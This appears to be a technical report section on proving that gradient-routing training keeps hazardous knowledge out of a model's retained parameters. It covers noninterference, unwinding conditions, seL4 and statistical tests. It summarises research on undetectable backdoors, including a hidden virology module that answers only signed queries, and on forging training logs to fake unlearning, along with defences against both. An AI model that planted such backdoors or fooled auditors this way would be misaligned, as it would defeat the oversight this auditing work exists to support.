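Trained networks usually fail exact noninterference by a small margin, so Wurm instead proposes comparing the outputs for two groups of inputs. For every input in one group, some input in the other must give nearly the same output, and vice versa. This condition nests "there is" inside "for every", and Wurm's best upper bound for the problem is one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes.

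Allowing a tolerance doesn't have to make verification harder. The condition could be that any two inputs with the same public part give outputs within δ of each other. This contains only "for every", so it stays in co-NP by the argument Wurm uses for other properties. The clinic's network would pass with δ = 0.01 if its secret number s is between 0 and 7, but anyone who knows the public test result could still work out s from the exact score.

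Wurm objects to exact noninterference on the assumption that the developer trains a network first and checks it afterwards. The clinic could instead leave s out of the network, which would then satisfy noninterference exactly, whatever the correlations in its data. Wurm recommends building in the required property this way for monotonicity, which requires, for example, that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. A network that is monotone by construction doesn't need the computationally demanding check.

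The equivalent design for containment is to finish training θ_R before using any forget data. Wurm's objection applies more strongly to SGTM, whose unlabeled batches train θ_R while θ_F is active. θ_R then almost inevitably depends on the forget data to some extent, and a developer has to argue that this dependence is harmless.

### What a dishonest developer can hide

An auditor who doesn't trust the trainer can't always avoid these questions by studying the weights closely, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

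Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and, if it is, changes its answer. An auditor who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one where the altered model's answer differs from the original's. A developer could use the same idea to hide a virology module that answers only signed questions. Someone who can inspect the weights might still notice the added computation.

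The second construction also hides the backdoor from people who have the weights. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if it uses the training data. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that applies randomly chosen waves to the input, and a similar type of ReLU network with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are hard.

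These results assume that the trainer is dishonest, the auditor has limited computing power and the cryptographic assumptions hold. They don't show that honest training leaves undetectable virology knowledge in θ_R by accident, or that anyone could hide a whole subject in a modern language model's weights this way. An auditor may still be able to verify the training itself, provided the auditor controls the random numbers or can check that they are genuine.

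It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks whose correct answers have suitable mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x. A user who wants f(x) can pick a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. A trigger hidden in x is unlikely to activate the backdoor because the model never receives x itself. Virology questions have no known structure of this kind.

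How the attacker plants the backdoor also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But an auditor who has never seen a triggered input has no such examples, and Kaneko's result doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists.

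### Different data, same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even an auditor who understood a model's weights perfectly could not use them to prove unlearning, because training with a document can produce the same weights as training without it.

Suppose a training batch contains a forget example with a gradient of 3 and a retain example with a gradient of 1, so the average gradient is 2. Two retain examples with gradients of 1.5 and 2.5 have the same average. With a learning rate of 0.01, either batch lowers the weight by 0.02. A dishonest developer can therefore train on the first batch, then edit the log to list the second.

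Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An auditor who recomputes each step from the log has to allow a small error, because computers round numbers differently, and a forged batch passes if it stays within that allowance. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for procedures, and that developers need to provide evidence that they ran the procedure they describe.

The argument assumes a developer who has the full log, is willing to falsify it and can find good enough substitutes. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) later disputed the last assumption. They found that the errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, so an auditor could easily detect them.

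*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that suitable substitutes are rare. For data with d dimensions and an allowed error of ε, the volume of substitutes shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. If d is 10 and r is 2, halving ε divides this upper bound by 16. A forger can still search for these rare substitutes, but Dixit and colleagues expect them to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

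Thudi and colleagues' argument doesn't undermine training noninterference, which is already a condition on the procedure T. It also doesn't rule out using the weights to show that containment has failed.

The argument may matter for containment as well as privacy. Even if retain data alone could have produced the same weights, the model could be more dangerous than a filtered one, depending on how the developer chose the batches. Thudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker taught a model behaviour absent from its training data just by choosing the order of ordinary examples. A specially selected sequence of retain batches could similarly carry information from the forget data, so the comparison should be with models that normal training on the retain data produces.

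### Proving that each training step is safe

The alternative is to verify the training procedure. Rushby gives three unwinding conditions that together guarantee noninterference, and they are easy to adapt to training.

Let L be everything that determines how retain batches update θ_R, apart from the batches themselves. It includes θ_R, its optimizer's running averages, its step counter and the state of its random-number generator. Two states of training are equivalent if they have the same L. The conditions are:

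- **Output consistency:** Equivalent states look the same to the observer. This holds automatically if the observer receives only θ_R.
- **Step consistency:** If two states are equivalent, processing the same retain batch leaves them equivalent.
- **Local respect:** Processing a forget batch doesn't change L.

Now take two training runs with the same seed and retain data. At each step, either both runs process the same retain batch, or each processes its own forget batch, which may be blank. Let L_k and L′_k be the values of L in the two runs after k steps. The proof is by induction:

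1. The runs have the same seed, so L_0 = L′_0.
2. Suppose L_k = L′_k. If the next batch is a retain batch, step consistency gives L_(k+1) = L′_(k+1).
3. If the next batches are forget batches, local respect gives L_(k+1) = L_k and L′_(k+1) = L′_k, so the two are still equal.

L is therefore the same in both runs after every step, including the last, and so is θ_R. If all the forget batches in the second run are blank, that run trains the filtered model, and the independence condition for containment holds.

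This is much easier than checking a finished network, because the proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It only requires knowing which values each update reads and which it changes. The conditions also identify exactly where current methods depart from noninterference:

| Feature of training | Condition it violates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM's unlabeled batches | Step consistency | θ_F affects the update to θ_R |
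| GRAM with p_cr above 0 | Step consistency | A module is active while the core learns from general text |
| GRAM with p_as above 0 | Local respect | Forget batches update the core |
| One AdamW optimizer for all parameters | Local respect | Forget batches shrink the running averages for θ_R |
| Clipping both parts' gradients together | Step consistency | θ_F's gradient affects the size of θ_R's update |

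In the two-parameter network, for instance, the same unlabeled example moves r from 0 to 0.10 if f is 0, but only to 0.09 if f is 0.1.

Violating a condition doesn't prove interference, because a later step might exactly reverse the change. But a developer can't simply ignore small violations. Suppose each step adds a difference of up to a to θ_R, and multiplies any existing difference by up to K. After n steps, the difference could be as large as

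a(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1)

If a is 0.000001, K is 1.001 and n is 10,000, this limit is about 22. The actual difference may be far smaller, but the proof no longer guarantees anything useful.

### What the proof takes for granted

The labels have to be complete. If virology papers end up in the retain data by mistake, the proof still holds, but the filtered model learns from them.

The runs also need matched steps and randomness, and θ_R needs its own optimizer state. If both parts share a random-number generator, a forget batch can change the random numbers the next retain batch gets, so a blank batch must draw as many random numbers as a forget batch would.

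Even with matched seeds, two runs on real hardware may differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Suliman and colleagues explain that some software runs brief speed tests to choose how to do a calculation, which can change the order of addition between runs. If these choices don't depend on the forget data, a developer can treat them as extra randomness and claim that the weights have equal distributions rather than equal values. But if processing forget data affects the speed tests, a little information about that data could in principle reach θ_R through the rounding.

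Finally, the code has to match its description. A proof about GRAM's intended design, for example, would have missed its accidental mixing of gradients. A developer can test for such errors one step at a time, without a second full training run. To test local respect, the developer processes a forget batch and checks that L is unchanged. To test step consistency, the developer takes two copies with the same L but different θ_F, gives both the same retain batch and compares the results. These tests can find errors, but they can't prove that none remain.

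Outsiders also need evidence that the developer ran this code on the stated data. A developer can prove cryptographically that a computation was correct. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a version for unlearning that is meant to resist forging and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish the result without revealing the data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving that training was done correctly takes considerably more work than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

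### The seL4 precedent

Researchers have proved information-flow security for real software. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe what they believe was the first complete machine-checked proof of this kind for a general-purpose microkernel, a very small operating-system core. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that run, so it rules out errors in the code as well as in the design. It uses a variant of intransitive noninterference, which allows information to pass only along the routes a policy permits.

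The proof's limits also matter for training. It covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, which seL4's FAQ says developers must deal with empirically. Slides by the same researchers, *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, restrict the result to single-core computers. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, hardware, and handwritten assembly and startup code worked correctly.

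Later work removed one of these assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported types of processor. People still review the startup code, assembly code and cache handling by hand. According to the same page, information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

A proof for training could similarly cover the code that assigns batches to parameters while assuming that the numerical libraries and processors work correctly. That code might be shorter than seL4, but the proof would have to assume the correctness of far more software, and of the thousands of processors that exchange gradients in a large training run. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for gradient routing.

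### Tests with planted facts

Without a proof, a developer can estimate how often an attack succeeds. Suppose the developer runs the planted-name test 300 times, with a new random name and a new training run each time, and the attacker never recovers the name.

If the true recovery rate is p, the probability of no recoveries in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 5% when p is about 1%, and lower for any higher rate. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a recovery. With one recovery in 300 runs, the limit is about 1.6%.

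The list of possible names should be long. With 1,024 names, an attacker who learns nothing from the model still has a 25% chance of guessing at least one correctly in 300 attempts. The test can also miss a substantial leak. A recovery rate of 1% is about ten times the rate from guessing, which corresponds to a leak of more than 3 of the 10 bits in each name.

Nobody will train a large model 300 times for this purpose. A developer could use small models instead, but would have to assume that the result also holds for large ones. Planting 300 names in one large model takes less compute, but a single coding error could expose all of them, so the attempts may not be independent, which would make the calculation invalid.

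The limit also applies only to the attacker in the test. On the network with two closed gates, all 300 attacks using ordinary training would fail, but an attacker who opened both gates by hand would succeed every time.

Planted names don't measure skills, so developers should also compare test scores from several ablated and several filtered models. If both groups' scores come from the same distribution and there are no ties, every ranking of the scores is equally likely. The chance that every ablated model outscores every filtered one is then 1 in 20 with three models in each group, and 1 in 252 with five. There is only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes, which is too few for this test. Overlapping scores wouldn't prove containment, since a small difference could easily go unnoticed.

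### Assurance for each method

How much a developer can prove depends mostly on how the forget data enter training. In every case, measurements of what remains apply only to the tests and attackers that the developer tried:

| Method | What a developer can prove | What a developer can measure | What a developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training never used the removed documents | The filter's error rate on a labeled sample, and the filtered model's capability | The missed documents and other retain data don't give a stronger attacker the capability |
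| Separate experts on a frozen base | Labeled forget data didn't affect θ_R | The labels' error rate, and the base model's capability | The same as for filtering, and that no later training changes θ_R using forget data |
| Gradient routing | Which batches can update θ_R directly, and full independence only if every step meets the unwinding conditions | Differences from filtered models in test scores, relearning speed and recovery of planted facts | Any remaining influence on θ_R is no help to a stronger attacker |
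| Unlearning after training | Approximate closeness to retraining for some certified methods, mostly on simple models | The same differences, if the developer can afford a filtered model | The capability is gone and not merely hidden from the tests |
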